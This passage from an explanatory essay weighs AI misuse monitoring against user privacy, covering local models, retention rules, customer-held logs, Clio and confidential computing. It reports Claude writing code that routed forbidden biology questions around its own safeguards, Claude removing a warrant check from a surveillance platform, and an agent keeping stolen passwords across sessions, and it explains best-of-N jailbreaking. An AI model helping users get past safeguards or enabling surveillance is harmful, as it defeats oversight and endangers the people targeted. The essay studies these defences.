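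OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people the company banned were increasingly using several models. The developer of the virus researchers' platform automated the switching between models. The software sent biology questions to more permissive models and included a test to check that no forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

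Local models can put a project out of a provider's reach. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can compile a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from that feature. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban didn't shut it down.

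The espionage cases don't fit the claim that monitoring catches only careless offenders, although the examples above seem to support it. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Such a group presumably knows how to avoid surveillance and can afford its own computers, yet it used Claude at every stage of its operations.

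Skilled attackers apparently accept some risk of discovery when they use hosted models, probably because the best ones are still well ahead of anything people can download. They try to reduce that risk with false identities and stolen keys. Nobody knows how many other attackers avoid hosted models, since those who never use one don't appear in a provider's reports.

Pushing offenders onto weaker models can also be a partial success. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher planning risky work on bird flu to its weakest models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. An offender who moves to a laptop model also gets a weaker assistant. This benefit shrinks as open models improve. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best hosted models by about four months, so blocking a new hacking ability on hosted models might give software companies only that long to prepare.

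### Sexual images and downloadable models

The clearest harm from downloadable models is sexual imagery. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase as 26,385%. The percentage is so large partly because the 2024 count was low, but thousands of videos in a year is alarming in itself. The count leaves out any videos that people made and never shared.

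Adults are victims too. People share small add-on files that adapt a general image model to a particular purpose, including depicting a specific person. Mai and colleagues cite research that found 35,000 variants, hosted on public sites, that can produce intimate images of people without their consent. In a 2025 study of these files, Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford counted nearly 15 million downloads. They found that 96% of the files targeted women, some of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

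Much of the harm from open-weight models doesn't involve local inference, though. Websites that digitally undress people in photographs attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month. If a site processes pictures on its own servers, its operator could check every upload, but the business depends on not doing so.

Monitoring is only useful if the provider is willing to act on what it finds, and large providers can fail at this too. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's hosted model Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

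A person who runs an image generator at home doesn't have to get past a provider's safeguards. That makes local models attractive to someone making child abuse images, which is the strongest reason to worry about these models now.

### What outsiders can still see

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they do with it. Mai and colleagues describe some indirect evidence that remains.

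Hosting sites count a model's downloads and often record which older model it came from. Users upload sample pictures that can make a file's purpose obvious. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, so they know who has the model but not what that person does with it. Much of this information is easy to falsify, and it disappears when people exchange files in private forums.

Images can provide evidence once people share them. Some generators add a watermark, an often invisible signal that identifies the model. If police find a watermarked image on a suspect's computer, the watermark may help show that the suspect made the image instead of downloading it. However, studies disagree about whether retraining a model removes the watermark. A ransom note written with a local model usually has no watermark.

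Private use can come to light. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The tip that led to him came from Instagram, where he had allegedly sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons could do far more damage than any of the crimes described so far, but there is much less evidence that AI models help people make them.

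*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. Between June and August 2025, roughly half of them could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

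The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists. We can't infer much from it about trained scientists, like those in Anthropic's 2026 cases, who already have the necessary laboratory skills.

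It also doesn't cover later models. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 from 2025, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, because the evidence has become uncertain. That uncertainty explains why Anthropic now restricts many biology questions, though it doesn't mean the models are dangerous.

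Local models lag behind hosted ones, but probably not by enough to make the trial more reassuring about them. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, and the trial ended in August 2025, so by December 2026 people could probably download models more capable than the ones its participants used. Models that score higher on general tests may not be more useful in a laboratory, so only another trial could show whether these models help novices more.

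### What local models add to the risk

Someone could misuse a local model to do something that was already easy without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to assess marginal risk, which is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do. An assessor names a specific threat, describes how serious it already is and what defenses exist, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor also considers how easily the defenses could adapt and states any assumptions.

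For local models, the comparison is

*marginal risk* = *harm with local models* − *harm if people had only search engines, hosted models and other tools*

The entries in the following table are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Harm | Added beyond search engines | Added beyond hosted models | Added beyond other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Large, because a search engine can't create them | Large where providers enforce their rules, small where undressing sites are available | Large, because manual editing takes skill and time |
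| Hacking | Moderate, because a model can carry out steps as well as explain them | Small for now, because hosted models are much better | Moderate, because free attack tools exist but take more labor |
| Virus work by novices | Probably small for mid-2025 models, unknown for newer ones | Unknown, because local models are weaker but have no provider's classifier | Unknown, because laboratory skill and materials remain obstacles |

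The case against local models is therefore strongest for sexual images. For hacking, the main danger is probably that there will be more attacks. The Chinese group in 2025 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. AI let a few people do work that used to require a team. As downloadable models catch up, more of that work will happen where providers can't see it.

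Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. Once one model that can produce abuse images is on thousands of computers, a second model of the same quality adds little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody takes responsibility for the total risk. Comparing each release only with the one before it can justify a long series of small increases.

### Private benefits and rare disasters

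Local models might give a little privacy to millions of people while helping a few to commit serious crimes. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Suppose 10 million people use local models and each values the extra privacy at $20 a year. The total benefit is $200 million a year. If local models lead to 50 additional extortion attacks that cost $2 million each, the harm is $100 million, half the benefit.

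Now suppose local models also slightly raise the chance of a man-made pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, which is less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Covid-19. The break-even probability is

$200 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000 a year. If local models raised the annual risk by more than that, the expected harm from the pandemic alone would exceed the entire privacy benefit. Nobody can measure such a small probability, and the biology trial doesn't come close to ruling it out.

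The argument from numbers works fairly well for ordinary crime but not for catastrophes. A civil libertarian can reply that almost any freedom looks too dangerous if an opponent may multiply an enormous harm by a guessed probability. The same reasoning could justify closing university libraries. This is a fair objection to acting on guesses alone, but it weakens if trials start to show that newer models substantially help people do dangerous work.

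Another objection is that privacy isn't a product with a price. The woman planning to leave a violent husband might value hers at far more than $20, and most people think the state needs a good reason to read anyone's private writing. But a child whose photograph someone turns into abuse material also has a right to privacy, and a dollar total is a poor measure of that right too.

Someone can accept the catastrophic risk without concluding that every chat should pass through a provider. Banning local models would do little about the copies people already have, and those planning a crime would be the least likely to delete theirs. Developers can do more before they release a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the training data seems to prevent misuse more reliably than trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. People have reversed that kind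 of removal by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the data is far from perfect and may make the model less useful to legitimate scientists, but it doesn't require anyone to read users' chats.

### Checks outside the model

Someone who wants to make a virus needs physical materials as well as advice. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop a dangerous project.

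1. A customer submits the genetic sequence they want to buy.
2. Software compares it with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If there is a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they need it.
4. The company fills the order, asks for more evidence or refuses.

This check works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, a local model or a textbook. It collects names and research plans, but only from people who order DNA, a tiny group compared with chatbot users.

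Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped the DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software. An update to the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Until at least 2025, neither the United States nor Britain legally required every supplier to screen its orders. Closing these gaps would probably protect the public more than reading ordinary people's biology questions.

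The checks on hacking are the victim's own defenses. Anthropic's 2026 cases involved familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. An organization that fixes these is better protected against all attackers, including those using models that no provider can monitor.

For sexual images, the law can punish what people do with a model. American federal law prohibits sharing intimate images of adults without their consent but not making or possessing them, according to Mai and colleagues. It also requires platforms to act within 48 hours on a valid request to remove an image. England and Wales also prohibit making such images without consent. In 2026 they banned image generators built to produce child abuse images, but not every general model capable of producing them.

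Minnesota's law targets websites and software that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. It exempts services that require substantial technical skill from the user, so it may cover the websites but not software that an experienced user configures at home. Focusing on the websites is reasonable given how many people visit them, but other laws would have to cover skilled offenders.

Laws against private possession can conflict with an older right to privacy. In the Wisconsin case, the judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the possession of obscene material at home. That protection doesn't extend to images of real children. The judge kept the charges for making and sending the images, and the government appealed the dismissal.

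## Anthropic's 30-day rule and the move to logs held by customers

Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group by noticing sustained activity over many requests. Such patterns are much harder to notice when a customer has zero data retention, because Anthropic then stores no prompts or answers except where the law or the fight against misuse requires it, though it keeps the results from its safety classifiers. In 2026 the company decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer on those terms. The resulting dispute produced two systems in which the customer, rather than the provider, holds the log.

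### From the 30-day rule to a public beta

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping for 30 days all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The rule applied even to organizations with zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These organizations could keep zero retention only on older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

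Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* bars employees from reading the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as after a classifier flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes all data after 30 days except what its systems have flagged or what the law requires it to keep.

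Many businesses still objected. For a bank, letting another company store its data can mean notifying all its customers and rewriting contracts. The GDPR allows storage that has a legal basis, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the problem when it claims that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. But a bank's lawyers could easily take months to approve the storage.

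Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Axios quoted the report in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

OpenAI didn't adopt a similar rule and on 19 August previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across several requests while preserving zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

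On 1 September, twelve weeks after its 30-day retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers, and that eligible customers could use Fable with ordinary zero data retention until the safeguards were ready. The 30-day rule is still the default, so headlines about Anthropic dropping its retention requirement were only partly right. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

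The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for the rule. The company had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests, but then waived it for months for customers it selected. Anthropic may have thought that a large bank was unlikely to attack anyone, but it also warns about criminals who steal such companies' credentials, and the exemption makes those thefts harder to detect.

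Both systems have since reached customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the AI consultancy Convective. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month, and it now refers developers to one of the paper's appendices. Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It is available on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

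### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

Some invented numbers show how much the combination matters. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask each of the three questions. After one question, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

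1/100,000 × 20 = 1/5,000.

After all three they are

1/100,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.08,

which is a probability of about 7%, or one in 13.

A classifier that discards each request before processing the next can never show more than a one-in-5,000 chance that a user is guilty, and no sensible provider would close an account on that basis. A one-in-13 chance is enough to justify a closer look, but 12 of every 13 people flagged would be innocent, so somebody has to check before the provider acts. The real chance is probably lower than one in 13, because the calculation treats the questions as independent and an administrator who asks one is likely to ask the others.

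Logs can also help detect repeated attempts, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that checks each request separately would block most of them, but one that keeps a log could detect after the first few dozen that a customer kept rewording the same request, and block the rest.

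Stolen credentials may be the best reason for a business to want this kind of monitoring. A thief with a company's API key can send requests that look ordinary individually, and only a change in the pattern reveals the theft. Automated agents are another danger. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organizations, described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

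All this supports keeping records for some time, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for that number. An attacker who knows how long logs are kept can also spread the work over a longer period, though this makes the attack much slower.

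### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's version for customers with zero data retention works roughly as follows.

1. The customer sends a prompt, the model answers, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule happens to select it, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
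3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert.

OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the exchange, even after a flag. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer can investigate with its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text, for instance to appeal.

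The second step could limit what the system finds. Houze's three questions look harmless, so the classifier might not refer any of them. If the sampling rule then picked one exchange in ten, the chance of storing all three would be one in a thousand. Sampling would pick up plenty of the thousands of requests in a long attack, but it might store too few from a short one for the system to connect. OpenAI could reduce this problem with a very sensitive classifier, but the customer would then store much more innocent text.

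OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers on particular models after notifying them in writing. It can then store their content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, where people can't read it unless the law requires a review. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can also have staff read what its classifiers flag, so a customer that chose OpenAI to avoid human review at Anthropic could still face it at OpenAI.

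### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic puts the organization's prompts and answers in cloud storage that the organization controls. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords or keys and work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it from the company's storage or feed it into the software they already use for other alerts. The team then looks up the conversations, which Anthropic's staff can't do.

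When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or directly from Google, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. These customers have to trust Amazon or Google, but they were probably already storing most of their files with them.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so the name doesn't guarantee all of these protections. A hospital that used only its own storage would have less protection than Anthropic describes for the whole system.

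Anthropic has also been less clear than OpenAI about what it learns when its software flags something. It says flags go directly to the customer. For customers with the temporary exemption, it says its enforcement systems still cover all traffic, so presumably it could still suspend an account under the new system.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it will do with it. The table covers these questions and a few others for the three arrangements.

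| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the log sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that resells Claude | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| What it holds | All prompts and answers | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Prompts and answers |
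| How long monitoring can look back | At least 30 days | 30 days | Not disclosed |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the log, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add a key that OpenAI needs in order to decrypt | The customer |
| What reads the log | Automated systems, then sometimes people | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
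| What the provider's staff can see | The text of flagged conversations | The category and severity of an alert | No prompts or answers |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic |

### Logs at hospitals and law firms

For a law firm, customer-held logs are a clear improvement on the June rule. If a lawyer asks Claude to summarize a client's account of a stabbing, a classifier might flag the request as violent. Under the June rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could then have read privileged material. With customer-held logs, the reviewer works for the firm and already owes the client confidentiality. Hospitals have similar reasons to want their own staff reviewing patients' records.

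The firm also gains some control over legal demands. A litigant like the Times, which got 20 million chats from OpenAI with a single motion, would have to seek logs from each customer separately. The firm would know about the demand, unlike the Times reporters whose email logs the government sought from Google, and it could claim privilege.

But firms that previously had no log now have one. An opponent in a lawsuit can ask for it, and the firm may have to preserve it once the suit begins. Convective advises companies to cover these records in their own retention and access policies, even though the contract still refers to "zero data retention".

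Employees may lose some privacy when their employer holds the logs. A nurse who asks the hospital's chatbot about her own depression would probably rather have the question stored on Anthropic's server than somewhere her hospital's security team can open it. Many employers could already read what staff typed. But while the new arrangement protects the hospital from Anthropic, it doesn't keep the nurse's questions private from her employer, and it may give her managers a more complete record than they had before.

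The same applies to members of the public who use a company's product. If a health app runs on Claude and the app's maker stores the logs, Anthropic's reviewers can't read a patient's questions, but the app's maker might.

### When the customer is the attacker

Both designs work best when the customer wants to catch the offender. A bank whose API key has been stolen has good reason to investigate an alert, and its security team can tell better than Anthropic whether a strange request came from a colleague.

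The designs work much worse if the customer is the offender. The consultant who built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service is unlikely to have reported himself. A fraudulent company could receive an alert about its own attack, learn how it was detected and change its methods. OpenAI would still know the alert's category and severity and could close the account, but it would have to decide whether to do so without reading the evidence. The customer would choose which evidence to offer in an appeal.

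Restricting the systems to approved organizations reduces this risk. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's reports would have had trouble passing as a regulated bank. But approval does little to stop a company that looks respectable and sells spying tools, or a government agency that spies on its critics.

Potential victims also become harder to warn. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic was able to notify the organizations under attack because its investigators had read the requests and knew the targets. An alert that gives only "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't identify anyone to warn. The customer may know the targets, but it might keep quiet if one of its employees was responsible. Public reports on misuse would also be less detailed. OpenAI could not have described the campaign against Japan's prime minister without reading the user's chats.

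Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks zero data retention in OpenAI's design moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). If a company's staff sent a million requests a month and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewing the 1,000 false alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Alerts based on patterns should be rarer, but neither provider has published figures that would let a customer plan for them.

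A customer that OpenAI suspends by mistake may also have to reveal confidential material to clear itself. If the customer is a law firm, the best evidence in its favor may be a privileged conversation. The firm would then have to show OpenAI the conversation and risk the privilege, or withhold it and risk staying suspended.

### Can customers check the promises?

OpenAI's promise that its "personnel" can't see the content says nothing about its software. Like the model itself, the monitoring software needs readable text to work with. A customer may hold the encryption key, but it must let the provider's software use that key or the monitoring won't work. While the software is running, somebody who could secretly alter it might be able to copy the text. (Confidential computing, on which OpenAI's Private Inference relies, is meant to deal with that problem.)

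Customers who control their own storage, keys and audit logs can see when the provider's software opened a record, and an unexplained burst of access would be suspicious. But those logs cover only the stored copy, not what happened to the original prompt on the provider's servers before the system wrote it to the customer's storage.

A white paper helps outside experts find flaws in a design, but it can't show that the software running today matches the description, or that next month's update will. Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that technology can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but acknowledges that software updates, appeals and incidents are among the remaining challenges.

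OpenAI also says openly that if its software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for a person to review, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI has a legal duty to report such material, and it is hard to see how it could do so responsibly without looking at the image.

A mistaken flag can have serious consequences. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him and closed his accounts. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the accounts. Pediatricians who send clinical photographs to a hosted model face a similar risk, regardless of the retention terms in their hospital's contract.

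### Clio and patterns in ordinary chats

Anthropic had already tried a different way to study many conversations without having people read them. In December 2024, a team led by Alex Tamkin published Clio, a method that summarizes chats and groups similar ones. Unlike the two business systems, Clio ran on chats from consumer accounts.

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as its topic, leaving out names and other private details.
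2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, because their summaries might identify someone.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, which Claude has arranged from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

An analyst might therefore learn that many people ask about leaving an abusive partner, without seeing the message from the woman whose husband is a sheriff's deputy.

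Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial multilingual chats whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked for private information at each stage and found that hardly any remained in the final summaries. Claude did much of that checking, so it may have missed the same private details both when summarizing and when checking. Artificial chats are also tidier than real ones, in which someone may ask about several unrelated topics.

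Clio found misuse that single-chat checks had missed. It exposed a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, which had flagged job seekers for pasting their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players for asking about combat. Finding such errors helps privacy because fewer innocent people's chats go to reviewers.

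Clio is limited as a safeguard against violence because the rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would also hide a lone teenager planning a shooting. Anthropic can relax the privacy rules for safety investigations and let a few authorized employees trace results back to individual accounts, which makes Clio more useful for enforcement but less private. Clio usefully reduces how much of users' chats people read, but it depends on Anthropic storing the original chats, which a court or a thief could still get.

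### Why consumers keep the old terms

Neither business system covers consumers. OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing to eligible businesses and developers, while people with Free, Plus, Go and Pro accounts keep their existing settings. Anthropic's retention policy still applies to people who subscribe to its strongest models without an enterprise account, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

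Bargaining power explains much of this. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and it consulted all the American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A bank that dislikes the terms can move millions of dollars in spending to OpenAI, while a person with a free account who leaves has almost no effect on either company's revenue.

There is also a practical reason. A company can appoint someone to review an alert about a colleague, but an individual would be reviewing alerts about herself. If OpenAI had privately notified Van Rootselaar that her chats looked like planning for gun violence and let her decide what to do, few people would call that a safeguard. Most people also don't rent cloud storage or manage encryption keys, though an app could handle both for them.

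Providers could still give consumers some of what businesses got. They could keep unflagged chats for less time, encrypt saved histories with a key on the user's phone, and log each time an employee opens a conversation. Anthropic already keeps such a log for business data under the 30-day rule. If providers showed each consumer the entries for her own account, perhaps after a delay when there is a police investigation, the woman in the example would at least know whether anyone had read about her husband.

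## Sealed hardware: can a provider run and check a model without reading the chat?

Even customers who hold their own logs can't see what happens to a prompt on the provider's servers. The prompt has to be readable somewhere in the data center for the model to process it, and users have to trust what the provider says about who else can read it there.

Confidential computing tries to make a user's chat readable only inside hardware that is supposed to keep out everyone else, including the people who run the machine. If this works, someone with a cheap phone could use a large hosted model with close to the privacy of a local one.

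### How a sealed machine answers a prompt

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that are too hard for the model on an iPhone, and it has documented the system unusually well. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through roughly these steps.

1. The server's hardware computes a measurement of its software, a long number that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the software changes the number.
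2. The hardware signs the measurement and ties it to the server's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that server. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the prompt to that server. The other computers that pass the message along don't have the key to read it.
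5. The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the request.

An ordinary provider could start saving prompts by changing a line of code, and nobody outside the company would know. If Apple did this, the software's measurement would change, and iPhones would not send anything until Apple entered the new version in the log. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so researchers could then find the change.

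Apple also left out the usual administrator tools, such as remote login and general-purpose logging. An outside company relays requests to hide the phone's IP address. A blind-signed token, like those described earlier for age checks, shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, and Apple's system picks those servers without knowing who is asking. Someone who secretly took over one server would therefore get a small share of the traffic and couldn't steer a particular person's prompts to it.

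Google has followed with a similar service called Private AI Compute, and WhatsApp uses one called Private Processing when people ask Meta's AI about their messages. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes WhatsApp's assurance that "no one, not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read the messages. Smaller companies, such as Tinfoil, rent out sealed access to open-weight models. A customer quoted by Tinfoil recommends its service for people who lack the hardware or expertise to run such models themselves.

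OpenAI is further behind. It presented Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. OpenAI lists it as an alpha product and hasn't published a price. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that it has no general release date, although the employee leading the project called the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone".

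Providers also have a selfish reason to want sealed hardware, since it can keep a model's weights encrypted. A thief would have to break the same protection that guards users' prompts to steal the model.

### Who users still have to trust

Anyone with the chip maker's signing keys could make a fake server look genuine, and Apple both makes the chips and runs the service. For this reason, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review, concluded that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, makes the same criticism.

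Apple has since partly addressed it. In 2026 it began moving some requests to Google's data centers, where they run on NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation for the most sensitive components will rest on at least two independent vendors, so that one dishonest vendor can't defeat it alone. Apple also keeps a public ledger of the machines and says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. Not all of these protections were in place when the preview began that summer.

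Users also depend on experts to read the published software, because a measurement isn't much use if nobody outside the company knows what software it belongs to. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, so researchers can inspect what is running but can't rebuild it from source to confirm that it matches. According to *OpenPcc*, Google publishes neither for its service, and Anthropic has released only a high-level white paper about its own design.

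Finally, users have to trust the software that carries out the check. An iPhone does it automatically, and most people would never do it any other way, but Apple wrote the iPhone's software too. If OpenAI offered sealed chats through its own app, users would be relying on that app to verify OpenAI's servers. That is still better than relying on a promise alone, because a researcher can examine the app to see whether it performs the check.

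### Breaking the seal

Researchers have broken the main commercial versions of this hardware several times since the autumn of 2025.

TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, uses a device that watches the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the researchers could build a dictionary that matched some encrypted values to the original data. Two earlier attacks had worked only on an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines. With a stolen key, an attacker can run a model on unprotected hardware and still pass NVIDIA's check. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

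In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a device that makes memory silently ignore new data. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates, where an old entry looks as valid as a new one. On Intel servers, they used the device to give a backdoored machine the same measurement as a trusted one.

Two other attacks on AMD servers need no extra hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can divert data while the machine sets up its defenses, so the startup checks succeed but important protections never switch on. *SKYFALL*, disclosed in November 2026, recovers data that a protected program left in the processor's cache.

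| Attack | Physical access | Control the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes, to fit a device at a memory slot | The operating system's kernel | Cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys on Intel |
| DDRop | One brief visit | The host's software, including its startup software | Forged attestation on Intel, tampered memory on Intel and AMD |
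| Mior | No | The host's software | Readable memory and forged attestation on AMD |
| Skyfall | No | Privileged software on the host | Samples of protected data on AMD |

In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar reported a weakness in the connection rather than the chip. A client can verify a genuine server, then unknowingly encrypt its data to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems.

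AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because its product is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. This is a problem for anyone who wants protection from the provider, since the provider or its cloud company controls the host's software and has physical access to the machines.

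Even so, sealed hardware makes reading a chat much harder. An employee at an ordinary provider may need only permission to open one, while reading one on sealed hardware requires tampering with the servers. If the service keeps no records, the attacker gets only what passes through after the tampering, and there is no archive of old chats like the 20 million the Times's lawyers requested.

Sealed hardware is much less reassuring for someone hiding from a government. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by the authorities as one way an attacker could reach a server. A reporter with leaked documents about an intelligence agency would still be safer with a laptop that never goes online.

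### What the protection costs

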